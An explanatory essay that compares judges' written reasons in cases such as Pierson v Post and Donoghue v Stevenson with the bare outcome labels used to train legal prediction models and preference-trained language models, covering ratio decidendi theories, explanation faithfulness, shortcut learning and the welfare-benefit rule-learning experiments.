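# Judicial Reasons and Learned Outcomes: Can Explanations from Language Models Do the Work of a Judge's Opinion?

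## What a judicial opinion contains and what an outcome label leaves out

In common-law systems, such as those of England and the United States, a court that settles a disputed point of law decides the case and publishes an opinion explaining the outcome. The explanation still matters after the case ends, because later courts may have to follow it and critics can cite it against the judge who signed it.

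Computer programs now make decisions of a similar kind. Researchers train them on thousands of past cases to predict who will win, and AI companies train chatbots on people's verdicts about which of two answers is better. The training data usually contain the outcomes without the reasons. A language model, the type of program behind ChatGPT, can still write a fluent reason for almost any decision, whether or not that reason influenced the decision. Looking at an actual judge's opinion is a useful first step in deciding whether such a text can serve the same purposes.

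### The five parts of a judgment

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* divides a typical common-law judgment into the facts, the legal issue, the reasoning about that issue, the ruling that resolves it, and the result (which party won). All five are easy to find in *Pierson v Post*, an 1805 decision by the New York Supreme Court of Judicature in a dispute over a dead fox. American law schools have taught the case for over a century.

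ASU Law's *Mock Class reading Pierson v Post* (2023) reprints the case's short statement of facts for prospective students. Post was chasing a fox with his dogs and hounds along a beach. Pierson, who knew about the hunt, killed the fox in Post's sight and carried it off. Post sued and won before a local justice, and Pierson took the case to the higher court.

The issue was whether chasing the fox had given Post a right in it on which he could sue. Both sides accepted that a fox is a wild animal and that people acquire wild animals only by "occupancy" (taking possession of them). The court therefore had to decide which acts count as occupancy.

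Judge Daniel Tompkins, writing for the majority, found little help in the English cases, most of which involved statutes or disputes between hunters and landowners, so he began with older legal texts. Under Justinian's *Institutes*, the Roman textbook, a huntsman gained no property through pursuit alone, and the jurist Puffendorf required actual bodily possession. Another scholar, Barbeyrac, thought this too strict. Tompkins partly agreed, but found nothing to show that even Barbeyrac considered pursuit enough. He also made the practical argument that a stricter test would serve certainty and public order, while allowing lawsuits based only on seeing or chasing an animal would be "a fertile source of quarrels and litigation".

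The court ruled that mere pursuit gives no right to a wild animal. The result was a reversal, so Post lost the judgment he had won in the lower court.

A precedent is a decision on a point of law that has authority over later cases. Most cases never become precedents, because the parties disagree only about what happened. People usually feel free to change their minds about their own past choices, but a court bound by a precedent has to follow it even if the judges think it was wrong, unless they have the power to overrule it. Lower courts generally cannot overrule the courts above them.

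Only the part of a court's reasoning called the *ratio decidendi*, or ratio, binds later courts. Here it is roughly the ruling about mere pursuit, though judges seldom label the ratio and lawyers have rival tests for identifying it. Other remarks are *obiter dicta*, which the court did not need for its result and which bind nobody. Tompkins remarked that a hunter may count as possessing an animal if he mortally wounds it and keeps up the chase, or if he has it in a net it cannot escape. Post had done neither, so these remarks are obiter, though a judge deciding a later case about a netted animal would surely want to read them.

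The ratio can also apply well beyond foxes. Fernandez's *Pierson v. Post, The Hunt for the Fox* describes how the case became a leading precedent for the "capture rule", under which an unowned resource such as oil, gas or groundwater belongs to whoever first brings it under control. Courts have cited the case less than its fame suggests. Fernandez lists thirty-three American cases that cite it, nineteen of them about wild animals.

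A court can distinguish a precedent that seems to apply, which means declining to follow it because of a relevant difference in the facts. Tompkins distinguished an English case about ducks by pointing out that the ducks had been in the plaintiff's own decoy pond, and so were already in his possession.

Two English contract cases show the move more fully. In *Balfour v Balfour* (1919), a husband working in Ceylon had promised £30 a month to his wife, who was staying in England on her doctor's advice. She sued for the money and lost in the Court of Appeal because the judges regarded the promise as an ordinary domestic arrangement, not a contract. In *Merritt v Merritt* (1970), a husband who had left for another woman signed an agreement to pay his wife a monthly sum and eventually transfer the house to her. The court enforced the agreement, distinguishing *Balfour* on the ground that the Merritts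 had separated.

This freedom has limits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the later court must keep the conditions in the earlier ratio when it adds its own, and its narrower ruling must still support the earlier result. But these formal limits don't settle which differences are relevant. Mrs Merritt's separation mattered because of the reason Mrs Balfour had lost. If Mrs Balfour had lost because her husband's promise was only spoken, the important difference would have been that Mr Merritt signed his.

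### The same case as a row of data

Legal judgment prediction is the task of predicting a court's order from the facts and claims of a case. In *The CLC-UKET Dataset*, Xie, Steffek and colleagues (2024) used a language model to extract the facts, claims, cited statutes and precedents, outcome and reasons from 19,090 judgments of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. They kept 14,582 cases for the prediction task, in which a program receives only the facts and claims and must output one of four labels: "claimant wins", "claimant loses", "claimant partly wins" or "other". Leaving out the reasons makes sense here, since they would reveal the outcome.

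In that format the fox case looks something like this:

| Facts | Claim | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Post was hunting a fox with hounds on a beach. Pierson knew this, killed the fox in Post's sight and took it away. | Pierson is liable to Post for killing and taking the fox. | claimant loses |

The last cell is an outcome label, which is the result attached to a case without any reason. It keeps only the fifth part of the judgment and leaves out the issue, the reasoning, the ruling, the obiter remarks, the duck case that the court distinguished and the names of the judges.

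What remains fits the court's rule about pursuit, but it fits other rules equally well, such as that whoever ends up holding a wild animal may keep it, or that nobody can sue over vermin. These rules give different results if a stranger takes a fox out of a hunter's net. Tompkins's opinion discusses nets, which the row does not mention. Thousands more rows would eliminate many of the wrong rules, but the rule left would not necessarily be the one the court gave.

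The row also doesn't show how open the case was. Judge Brockholst Livingston dissented. He thought that foxes were pests whose destruction the law should encourage, and that few gentlemen would keep hounds if a "saucy intruder" could take the prize. He would have given the fox to a pursuer with a reasonable prospect of catching it. If his colleagues had agreed, only one cell in the row would be different.

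The facts in *Pierson v. Post* are less neutral than they look. Tompkins called the case one of "mere pursuit", whereas Livingston described a hunter about to seize his prey. The Historical Society of the New York Courts' *Pierson v. Post, 1805* summarises Post's position as a claim that "hot pursuit" was enough, but Fernandez quotes Post's lawyer conceding that pursuit alone gives no property in a wild animal. If the lawyer did concede this, then describing the chase as mere pursuit largely decided the case.

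Modern datasets have the same problem. Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, using 33,158 individual claims from the Employment Tribunal and summaries of facts taken from judgments written after the decision. They identified 200 three-word phrases that seemed to leak the result, such as "claimant failed to", and trained a simple model on those phrases alone. It scored 56.07 on Macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that weights each type of outcome equally. The same kind of model with its full vocabulary scored 62.27, and legal experts working from the same summaries scored about 51.

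When the researchers removed the 200 phrases and retrained the model, its score fell only to 61.62, so it was not relying on leaks alone. That is moderately reassuring, but the list of phrases was rough. A language model had compiled it, and a law professor who checked a sample of 30 phrases agreed with that model's classification only 53% of the time. Some leaks probably remained in the text.

### How a program learns, and where its reasons come from

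The prediction programs above use supervised learning. A developer supplies many inputs paired with the desired outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the program until the program's outputs mostly match the desired ones. The program can then process new inputs. In the fox case, the procedure checks only whether the program outputs "claimant loses", so a program that applies the court's rule scores the same as one that relies on a telltale phrase.

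A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous quantity of text. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) gives the example of "Once upon a…", which a model will probably continue with "time". This stage, called pretraining, produces a model that can continue almost any text, including text its makers don't want it to write. Further training on narrower data, called finetuning, shapes its behaviour.

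One common form of finetuning is preference training. People compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one, and the training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. Each comparison leaves a record, "answer A preferred", which is an outcome label just as "claimant loses" is.

According to Caputo, training data constrain a model much as precedent constrains a judge, and the model's answer is "a kind of holding". The parallel is useful, but in Caputo's account the judge also gives reasons, which inform whoever decides the next case. A bare preference label contains no reasons. Two people may prefer the same answer, one because it is accurate and the other because it is polite, and their labels will be identical.

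Reasons can also appear in a language model's output. A chain of thought is the text the model writes as its reasoning before or alongside its answer. When this text comes first, the model uses it as input when writing the answer, so the written reasoning can affect the answer, though it may not have done so in a given case.

Some systems rule this out by design. *Vichara* (2026) describes a system for predicting Indian appeals in which a language model first predicts the outcome, 1 if the appellant gets at least part of what they asked for and 0 otherwise. (The fox case, "claimant loses" in the table above, would be a 1 here, since Pierson's appeal succeeded.) A language model then receives that prediction and the case material, and writes an explanation under headings such as legal issues, applicable law, analysis and conclusion. The explanation has much the same parts as a judgment. It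 cannot have produced the prediction, because the model already had the prediction when it wrote the explanation, although both draw on the same earlier analysis of the case.

Checking whether a predicted outcome is correct does not show how good the reasoning behind it is. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) describes two pieces of machine reasoning that both predict that an insurance claim will be dismissed. Only one considers whether the accident was external, as the policy required. A lawyer would find that one more useful, but both get the same score for accuracy.

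### Causes and justifications

"What was the reason for this decision?" can be a request for a causal explanation or for a justifying reason. A causal explanation describes what produced the decision. A justifying reason is a consideration offered to show that the decision is right, whatever caused it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax will help to reduce child obesity, which is a reason in its favour. But suppose the government introduced it because several ministers hold stock in a maker of low-sugar drinks, which stands to gain from the tax. The shareholdings then explain the tax but do not justify it. The effect on obesity at least helps to justify the tax, even if it motivated nobody in the cabinet.

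If the ministers now say that they acted to protect children's health, they are offering a rationalisation, which is a reason given for a decision that something else produced. That reason may still be an excellent argument for the tax. An explanation is faithful if the decision depended on the stated reason, so that changing the reason would have changed the decision where it should. One could test the ministers by showing them good evidence that the tax has no effect on obesity and seeing whether they lose interest in the tax. A faithful explanation can still be a terrible justification, as it would be if a minister admitted to voting for the sake of the shares.

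So a good argument may have had no influence, and an influential one may be bad. The law adds two further concerns, about what a reason commits other people to and about who has to stand behind it. That makes four questions to put to any stated reason, whether a judge or a machine produced it:

1. Did it drive the decision?
2. Does it bind later decisions?
3. Does it justify the result?
4. Who answers for it?

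Lawyers commonly take a judge's opinion to meet all four. Judges present their reasons as the ones that led them to their decision. In the Court of Appeal, for example, Lord Justice Duke undertook to state "the grounds which have led me to the conclusion" that Mrs Balfour must lose. The doctrine of precedent turns part of the reasoning into law for later courts. Judges also set out their authorities and arguments in public, where the losing party can attack them. Sometimes a colleague does so in a dissent, as Livingston did.

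The judge who answers for a decision is named on the opinion, many courts have a legal duty to give reasons, and a higher court can often reverse the decision. Livingston wrote in his dissent that he and his colleagues would decide the dispute over the fox as well as they could and leave any mistake for "a higher tribunal" to correct.

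## Finding the binding reason in a decided case

A lawyer who wants to rely on a case first has to work out its ratio, the part that binds later courts. Lawyers have disagreed for more than a century about how to do this. If they can find different ratios in the same opinion, a judge's written reasons determine less than they seem to.

### A snail in a bottle

The usual teaching example is *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a Scottish appeal decided by the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom. The Session Cases report reprints Mary Donoghue's version of events. On 26 August 1928, she was in a café in Paisley with a friend, who ordered her ice cream and a ginger beer. The owner poured some of the ginger beer over the ice cream, and she drank it. When her friend poured out the rest, a decomposing snail floated out of the dark, opaque glass bottle. Donoghue became ill and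 claimed £500 from David Stevenson, who had made the ginger beer.

Mrs Donoghue had no contract with anybody because her friend had bought the drink. Courts had generally refused to make manufacturers pay people outside the contract unless the product was dangerous in itself or the manufacturer knew it was dangerous. The Scottish appeal court had recently rejected a similar claim about a mouse in a ginger beer bottle, and it rejected hers too. The House of Lords reversed the decision in her case by three votes to two.

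A lawyer looking for the ratio starts with the disputed question of law, which here is whether a manufacturer owes a duty of care to a consumer who did not buy from him. The lawyer then identifies the result and the facts behind it. In this case the judges assumed the alleged facts were true in order to settle the law, so they never decided whether there was a snail. Next, the lawyer keeps only the propositions of law that the judges in the majority needed to get from those facts to that result. If several judges wrote opinions, the lawyer also looks for the points on which the majority agreed.

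That leaves a draft rule, and the lawyer still has to choose how widely to word it. According to The Law Project's *Ratio decidendi and obiter dictum*, an Australian guide to the procedure, later courts settle how general the rule is.

### Wambaugh, Halsbury and Goodhart

In the 1890s, Harvard law professor Eugene Wambaugh proposed a test for whether a court needed a proposition to reach its decision. The reader inserts a word that reverses the proposition's meaning, then asks whether the court could have reached the same result had it accepted the reversed version. If it could, the proposition is not the binding reason, or ratio.

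Chief Justice Vaughan had already made much the same point in a 1672 judgment, which Lord Leggatt (2024), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, quotes in his lecture *Precedent in English Law*. Vaughan wrote that an opinion has no authority if the court could have given the same judgment while holding the opposite opinion.

The test works well on some remarks in *Donoghue*. Lord Atkin, who gave the majority's best-known speech, said that makers of soap and cleaning powder must be liable to the people who use them. If we reverse that, Mrs Donoghue still wins, so the remark is obiter. If we reverse "makers of bottled drinks owe a duty to the people who drink them", she loses, so that proposition passes the test.

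But the wider proposition "makers of household goods owe a duty to the people who use them" also passes the test, because if no such maker owes a duty then Mr Stevenson doesn't either. That proposition covers soap, which the test has just excluded. If we instead reverse it to "not all makers of household goods owe a duty", it fails the test, since ginger beer might be one of the products that carry a duty. So whether a proposition passes depends on how we reverse it. The test also breaks down when a court gives two independent grounds. If a judge rejects a claim because there was no contract and also because it came too late, the claim still fails when we reverse either ground, so the case seems to have no ratio.

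A different approach is to look for the binding part of a case in the court's arguments. Valvoda, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *What About the Precedent*, attribute this view to the English judge Lord Halsbury. On this view, a later judge should extract the legal test from the earlier judge's reasoning and treat the facts as secondary.

"Halsbury's view" is an odd name for this position. Alexi's *The law is not a logic but a code* reproduces a passage from *Quinn v Leathem* (1901) in which Halsbury insisted that every judgment applies to its particular facts, and that its general expressions are not meant to state the whole law. I therefore treat the name only as a label.

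A standard English textbook, Cross and Harris's *Precedent in English Law*, takes a similar view without naming him. Leggatt quotes its definition of the ratio as any rule of law that the judge expressly or impliedly treated as "a necessary step in reaching his conclusion".

Atkin mainly argued in *Donoghue* that the scattered cases on negligence must share some general principle. He identified it as the duty to take reasonable care not to injure one's neighbour, meaning "persons who are so closely and directly affected by my act" that I ought to have them in mind. If this is the ratio, the case governs drivers and doctors as well as makers of ginger beer. But in the same speech Atkin warned against stating the law more widely than necessary, and said that in this field "the actual decision alone should carry authority". A reader who follows his arguments arrives at a principle that Atkin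 seems not to have wanted to make binding.

*Ratio Decidendi and Rules of Law*, an article in the Canadian Bar Review, examines four reasons for not taking the ratio from the judge's own statement of the law. The judge may have stated no rule, the stated rule may be too wide, it may be too narrow, or the judges in an appeal may state unrelated rules.

Arthur Goodhart, an American-born legal scholar working in England, argued in 1930 that the ratio, or binding reason, of a case lies in its material facts and outcome. Many opinions contain little reasoning, but the cases they decide are still binding. A later court that faces the same material facts must reach the same result.

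Goodhart relied on the opinion to identify the facts the judge considered material. Without an opinion, he would count every fact in the record as material unless it was obviously irrelevant, which would make the precedent much narrower. *Donoghue* without its speeches might bind only in cases about snails in opaque bottles of ginger beer. We learn from the speeches that the dark glass mattered because nobody could inspect the drink, so a sealed tin should count too.

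The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that without the court's reasoning there is no coherent way to pick the material facts. Its example is a person who receives trust property without paying for it and has to give it back. It is true that the recipient paid nothing, paid too little, and paid less than the best price on the open market, and any of these could be the material fact.

In the Bond Law Review, Professor Lücke defends a modified version of Goodhart's theory. In this version, later courts apply the actual facts by analogy, and a fact is "material" if it is important for justifying the decision. That seems more workable, but it brings justification back into a theory that was meant to use only facts and outcomes.

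### How general is the rule?

All three methods run into the same difficulty, which is how to describe the thing that made Mrs Donoghue ill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a bottle of ginger beer is a beverage, a consumable, an article for human use, and something that can cause injury if its maker is careless. Each description gives a different rule:

| The manufacturer's duty covers | Lemonade | Chocolates | Soap | A house |
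| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beverages | Yes | No | No | No |
| Things people eat or drink | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Articles for human use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Anything that careless production can make dangerous | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every row fits the facts and the result of the case. Atkin's opinion helps to choose between the rows, since he mentioned chocolates and soap with approval. But it does not identify a single correct row, because he began by asking about "an article of drink", moved on to "articles of common household use", and stated his neighbour principle without mentioning products.

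Professional readers have not agreed either. ICLR's *Ratio decidendi*, a glossary entry from a publisher of English law reports, says that the headnote (the summary at the top of a report) should ideally contain an accurate statement of the ratio. The headnote in Session Cases limits the duty to "a product intended for human consumption", so a reader relying on it would conclude that the ratio does not cover soap.

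Lord Buckmaster, dissenting, saw no reason why a duty that covered ginger beer should not cover every manufactured article, and then houses. "If one step, why not fifty?" he asked. He had little patience with small factual differences, and remarked that the earlier Scottish case differed from this one only because "a mouse is not a snail".

Courts have read *Donoghue* in different ways over time, though the words of Atkin's speech have stayed the same. At first they read it as a case about manufacturers whose products injure people. Decades later, English courts built a broad test for negligence on the neighbour principle, and then abandoned that test. Buckmaster's worry about buildings was still relevant in *Woolcock Street Investments Pty Ltd v CDG Pty Ltd* (2004), where the High Court of Australia had to consider whether an engineer owed a duty of care to a later owner of commercial premises.

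### Later readers make the ratio

A court can try to prevent this by stating its ratio explicitly, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that later courts are not bound by the exact wording. Precedents differ in this way from statutes, whose enacted words are authoritative. Leggatt gives the example of *Rylands v Fletcher*, a nineteenth-century case in which water escaped from a reservoir and flooded a neighbour's mine. Lawyers have argued ever since about which activities and injuries "the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher*" covers, and those arguments are not just about what the original words mean.

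In 1957 Mr Justice Devlin held that only the judge who decides a case can determine which of his remarks belong to the ratio. Lord Reid, a long-serving member of the House of Lords, took nearly the opposite view. He preferred several speeches in important cases because lawyers tended to treat phrases from a single speech like clauses in an Act of Parliament. Leggatt thinks this habit may be growing.

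In *Donoghue*, two judges constructed different ratios from one earlier case, *George v Skivington* (1869). A chemist had sold a man a hairwash, knowing that the man's wife would use it. The hairwash injured her, and the court allowed her claim. Atkin took this as direct authority that a maker owes ordinary care to the expected user. Buckmaster thought the decision made sense only as an extension of an older case about fraud, and wanted it "buried so securely" that it would stop troubling the law.

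So a judge's explicit reasons differ less from a bare outcome label than they first appear to, because in both cases somebody has to infer a rule that the source does not fully specify. The opinion still rules out many possible rules. Anyone who has read Atkin's speech would know that the snail was not essential, whereas a program given only the facts and the result might treat it as essential. But a developer who trains a system on opinions is supplying evidence about the rule, and should not assume that the text fully states it.

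### Rules, principles and the balance of reasons

The disagreement about method stems from a disagreement about what a precedent is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists have understood precedents as rules, as applications of underlying principles, and as decisions on the balance of reasons.

If precedents are rules, a court that decides a new point of law acts somewhat like a legislature, and later courts apply the rule it made. Leggatt traces the popularity of this theory to Jeremy Bentham and John Austin, who argued that judges make the common law and should stop pretending to discover it. The theory explains why lawyers separate the ratio from obiter remarks, but it explains the practice of distinguishing cases less well.

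Suppose a manufacturer carelessly sells contaminated soup in a sealed tin, with a label telling people to boil it. A customer eats it cold and falls ill. This falls within the rule in the Session Cases headnote, but a trial judge might distinguish *Donoghue* because of the label and find for the manufacturer. If *Donoghue* laid down a rule, the trial judge has narrowed it, despite having no power to overrule the House of Lords. It is hard to see why a legal system would let trial judges narrow such a rule but not overrule it. Rules are also supposed to treat a class of cases alike despite their differences, and distinguishing lets a court escape the rule by finding a difference.

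The legal philosopher Joseph Raz replies that the later court may make only those changes that the earlier court would have made. Frederick Schauer replies that there is a presumption against distinguishing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds neither limit in what courts do. Lawyers also usually think that distinguishing leaves the law unchanged, because the law already contained the exception, although nobody had mentioned it. Stevens (2018), in *Reasoning by Precedent*, notes that Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin, two of the strictest defenders of rules, accept the problem and would get rid of distinguishing.

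On the theory of underlying principles, the justification for the earlier decision is binding. The judge in the soup case would ask why Mr Stevenson was liable. If the reason was that consumers could not protect themselves from a hidden danger, it may not extend to someone who ignored a clear instruction. The theory makes it natural to distinguish cases, and it explains why judges write at length about their reasons but take little trouble over the wording of the ratio.

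However, courts distinguish cases on any good ground, including ones unrelated to the original justification. The theory also does not easily explain what the ratio is for. A later court has to follow or distinguish a precedent only if the new facts fall within its ratio, while a case that is merely similar can persuade but does not bind. If the justification were binding, this difference would disappear.

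One version of the theory, which Michael Moore has defended, holds that courts are bound by the set of principles that best fits and justifies the results of all past decisions together. Of these theories, this one comes closest to learning from outcomes, but a program that predicted every past result correctly would meet only half of the requirement, because the principles must also justify the results.

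The remaining theory, associated with Grant Lamond, treats a precedent as a decision about which reasons were stronger on particular facts. The ratio lists the facts that the court considered decisive, and later courts must assume that the earlier court weighed them correctly. The judge in the soup case may rely on the label, because there was no such label in *Donoghue*. But the judge cannot reject the claim on the ground that the soup was a gift, since Mrs Donoghue's drink was also a gift and she won.

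A judge who dislikes a precedent might still try to escape it by pointing to some trivial new fact. Lord Denning once dismissed a House of Lords decision about a paint shop by saying it would bind only if there was "another such paint shop anywhere". Lamond's theory rules this out by requiring the new fact to be a real reason for a different result, even assuming the precedent was right. Alexander doubts that judges can generally make such comparisons.

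Of the three theories, this one seems to fit distinguishing best, and it underlies the formal reason model of precedent. But it does not help anyone find the ratio because, as Stevens points out, the formal models start with facts that somebody has already sorted into those that supported the decision and those that the court found were outweighed.

### Do a precedent's facts or its arguments predict more?

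Valvoda and colleagues used 9,585 cases from the European Court of Human Rights to try to compare the views they call Halsbury's and Goodhart's. The court hears complaints that states have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Its judgments put the facts and the legal arguments under separate headings, so a program can read one without the other.

The researchers trained a language model to predict which articles of the Convention the court would find violated. One version read only the facts of the new case. A second also read the facts and outcomes of the precedents the court had cited, and a third read the arguments and outcomes of those precedents instead. If a precedent matters for its arguments rather than its facts, the third version should predict best.

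They measured the improvement in nats. A nat is a unit of information, like a bit but based on natural logarithms, and learning how a fair coin landed is worth one bit or about 0.69 nats. The results were as follows:

| What the model read | Remaining uncertainty (nats) | Information added (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New case's facts | 2.99 | – |
| New case's facts, plus precedents' facts and outcomes | 2.81 | 0.18 |
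| New case's facts, plus precedents' arguments and outcomes | 2.68 | 0.31 |

The paper's abstract gives 0.38 nats for arguments, but 0.31 is the figure to use because it appears in the results table and matches the subtraction. The abstract also describes the information from facts as 58% less than that from arguments, but the figure for facts, 0.18 nats, is about 58% *of* 0.31, or 42% less.

Both improvements are statistically significant but modest. The precedents' arguments removed about 10% of the uncertainty that remained after the model read the new case, and their facts removed about 6%. The arguments raised the model's typical probability for the correct outcome by about 36%, compared with 20% for the facts.

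The pattern varied between articles. Arguments did better on Articles 3 (prohibition of torture) and 10 (freedom of expression). Facts did better on Articles 2 (right to life), 4 (slavery and forced labour), 9 (thought, conscience and religion) and 11 (assembly and association). The authors also list Articles 13 and 18, but neither kind of text helped there.

Valvoda and colleagues suggest that judges resort to comparing facts where the legal concept is harder to define. That is possible, but "inhuman or degrading treatment", which Article 3 also prohibits, is hardly precise. The explanation is a guess, because there were too few cases on individual articles for conclusive significance tests.

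The model also received very little of the precedents' text. Its input was limited to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) from the new case and another 512 for the precedents and their outcomes, although the average case cited about ten others in the collection.

A bigger problem is that the arguments discuss articles of the Convention by number, while the facts never mention them. A precedent's arguments therefore reveal which articles were in dispute, including those the court found were not violated. A new case that cites the precedent probably concerns some of the same articles. Some of the advantage of arguments could come from this clue about the subject rather than from the reasoning.

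The court also differs from a typical common-law court in that it is international, applies a written convention, and has no formal doctrine binding it to its own past decisions. Its guidelines and outside research suggest that it follows its precedents in practice, which makes the experiment relevant to how judges use past cases. But information that helps predict a decision is not necessarily what binds the court.

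A later study of the same court supports the same conclusion. Santosh, Haddad and Grabmair (2024), in *ECtHR-PCR*, collected 15,729 judgments and built search systems that receive only the facts of a new case and try to find the earlier cases the court went on to cite. All three search methods they tested did better when they searched the legal reasoning of earlier cases than when they searched the facts. With the method that improved most, the top 100 results contained 32.2% of the cited cases on average, up from 24.7%.

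This tests which cases judges cite, not how they decide, so it supports the earlier result only indirectly. Searching the reasoning alone worked slightly better than searching the reasoning and the facts together. Santosh and colleagues suggest this is because the reasoning sections repeat the important facts and leave out the rest. If so, some of the apparent support for Halsbury's view also supports Goodhart's, since the judges treated those repeated facts as material.

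## Learning a rule from labelled outcomes and checking which rule was learned

Lawyers disagree about the ratio of *Donoghue* even though they can read the judges' speeches. A program trained on outcome labels has only the facts and the results. It can still predict well, but good predictions do not show which rule it has learned, and that rule is sometimes badly wrong.

### Many rules fit the same labels

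A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. For example, it might read the facts of a case and give a probability that the claimant wins. To train it, a developer computes a penalty for each past case, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the actual result. If the claimant won, the penalty is about 0.11 if the classifier had put the chance of that at 90%, and about 2.30 if it had put it at 10%. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce the total penalty.

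The penalty depends only on the probability and the label. Two rules that give the same probabilities in every training case therefore get the same penalty, even if they would treat a new case very differently.

In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, on cases that all fit two different rules. Each case consists of two numbers and an answer, such as 8 and 12 with the answer 10. Adding 2 to the first number always gives the answer, and so does subtracting 2 from the second. For a pair like 17 and 5, however, the first rule gives 19 and the second gives 3. The trained model followed the first rule in 65.3% of tests and the second in 34.7%. Since both rules fit the labels equally well, the uneven split must have come from something else, such as the order of the numbers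 or the model's earlier training.

The developer needs cases on which the two rules disagree, and even a million more cases built the same way as the existing ones would not help. The developer has to suspect that there are two rules before looking for such cases.

### Two raters, one label

Preference training has the same problem. Developers often begin by training a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score. They link the scores to people's choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two answers, then:

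P(A preferred to B) = exp(s(A)) / [exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(s(B) − s(A))]

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made more probable, using the same kind of penalty as before.

Suppose a user asks how much of a painkiller to take. Answer A gives the dose and tells the user to check with a pharmacist, while answer B does neither. One rater chooses A because it gives the dose. Another thinks a chatbot should never give doses, but chooses A because it at least sends the user to a pharmacist. Their choices produce the same record, "answer A preferred", even though they disagree about whether the chatbot should give the dose.

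Now imagine two very simple reward models, one matching each rater, that add up points for these two features:

| Reward model | Points for giving the dose | Points for the referral | Chance that A beats B | Chance that a dose alone beats a referral alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matches the first rater | 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| Matches the second rater | −1 | 3 | 88% | 2% |

Both models fit the recorded choice equally well, because in each the points add up to 2, but their predictions for the last comparison are almost opposite. Real reward models are large networks rather than two columns of points, but they too learn only from the comparisons people have collected. If every helpful answer in the data also contains a referral, we can't tell from the choices whether people wanted the help or the referral.

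### The welfare-benefit experiment

In 1993, the computer scientist Trevor Bench-Capon tested whether neural networks, programs made of layers of simple connected units, could learn a legal rule from decided cases. He invented the rule himself, so he could compare it with what the networks learned. *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) repeated the experiment with modern methods and more data.

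The rule concerns a fictional benefit that helps elderly people visit a husband or wife in hospital. A claimant qualifies only by meeting all six conditions:

1. The claimant has reached pension age, which is 60 for women and 65 for men.
2. The claimant has paid at least four of the last five contributions.
3. The claimant is the patient's spouse.
4. The claimant is not absent from the United Kingdom.
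5. The claimant has less than £3,000 in capital.
6. The claimant lives less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

The last condition makes little sense as policy, but it is a useful test because the distance and the type of patient affect eligibility only in combination. Each case also contained 52 irrelevant facts to make the task harder. Half of the claimants in the training data were eligible.

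Bench-Capon's networks classified about 99% of new cases correctly. He then built cases that met every condition except possibly one, so the correct result depended on that condition alone. Testing the networks on these cases showed that they had not learned the conditions about age and distance.

Steging and colleagues measured this more precisely. Their results for a network with three hidden layers (layers between the input and the output), averaged over 50 runs, were as follows:

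| Test | Accuracy after 2,400 training cases | Accuracy after 50,000 training cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary new cases | 98.9% | 99.8% |
| Only age and sex decide the result | 50.5% | 64.5% |
| Only distance and type of patient decide the result | 50.0% | 64.2% |

Exactly half of the claimants in the distance test were eligible, so approving everybody would also score 50%. In the age test, 57.5% were ineligible, so refusing everybody would score 57.5%, which is better than the network trained on the smaller set did. A network trained on about twenty times as much data still learned these conditions poorly.

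This happened because of how the ineligible claimants were generated. Each was designed to fail one condition, but most of the other facts were random, so on average these claimants failed 4.1 of the six. A claimant who was too young would usually also have missed contributions, been abroad, had too much capital, or not been the patient's spouse. If those facts are random, the chance of passing all four of those conditions is about 1.4%. A network could therefore ignore age and distance and almost always be right. Bench-Capon found that four of the six conditions were enough to classify 98.95% of cases correctly, which left about one percentage point to gain from learning the other two.

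The networks could learn the missing conditions. When Steging and colleagues removed the other four conditions and the irrelevant facts, networks of the same kind scored about 98% or more on both dedicated tests. The earlier networks had missed these conditions because they could fit the original training data well without them.

This matters in practice because people who apply for a benefit probably meet most of its conditions. Steging and colleagues also tested the networks on cases in which every ineligible claimant failed exactly one condition. The accuracy of the three-layer network fell from 98.9% to 71.0% with the smaller training set, and from 99.8% to 82.9% with the larger one.

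### Testing one condition at a time

Steging and colleagues turned this into a general checking method with three steps:

1. Measure the program's ordinary accuracy, and continue only if it is high enough.
2. Ask someone who knows the field to design test cases that each depend on one part of the rule.
3. Run the program on those cases and compare its answers with the correct ones.

The method is similar to unit testing, in which software developers check each component of a program separately. It works on any classifier because the checker only needs to see the classifier's answers.

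The researchers also tried it on a real rule, the Dutch law on when a person must pay for damage caused by a wrongful act. One requirement is that the act is imputable to the person, meaning that it results from their fault or from a cause for which they are accountable by law or common opinion. The researchers reduced the law to ten yes-or-no facts, which gives 1,024 possible cases, and trained networks on 500 cases drawn from these.

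The networks got about 98% to 99% of ordinary test cases right. On the dedicated test of imputability, they scored between 91% and 94%. This is only a few points above the 87.5% they would have scored by finding a duty to pay in every case, since only 16 of the 128 cases were not imputable.

Steging and colleagues report that the networks wrongly found a duty in 87.5% of the cases where the act was not imputable, and conclude that they largely ignored imputability. That error rate seems inconsistent with the overall scores, which imply that the networks were wrong in roughly half to three quarters of those cases, though even half would be serious for defendants.

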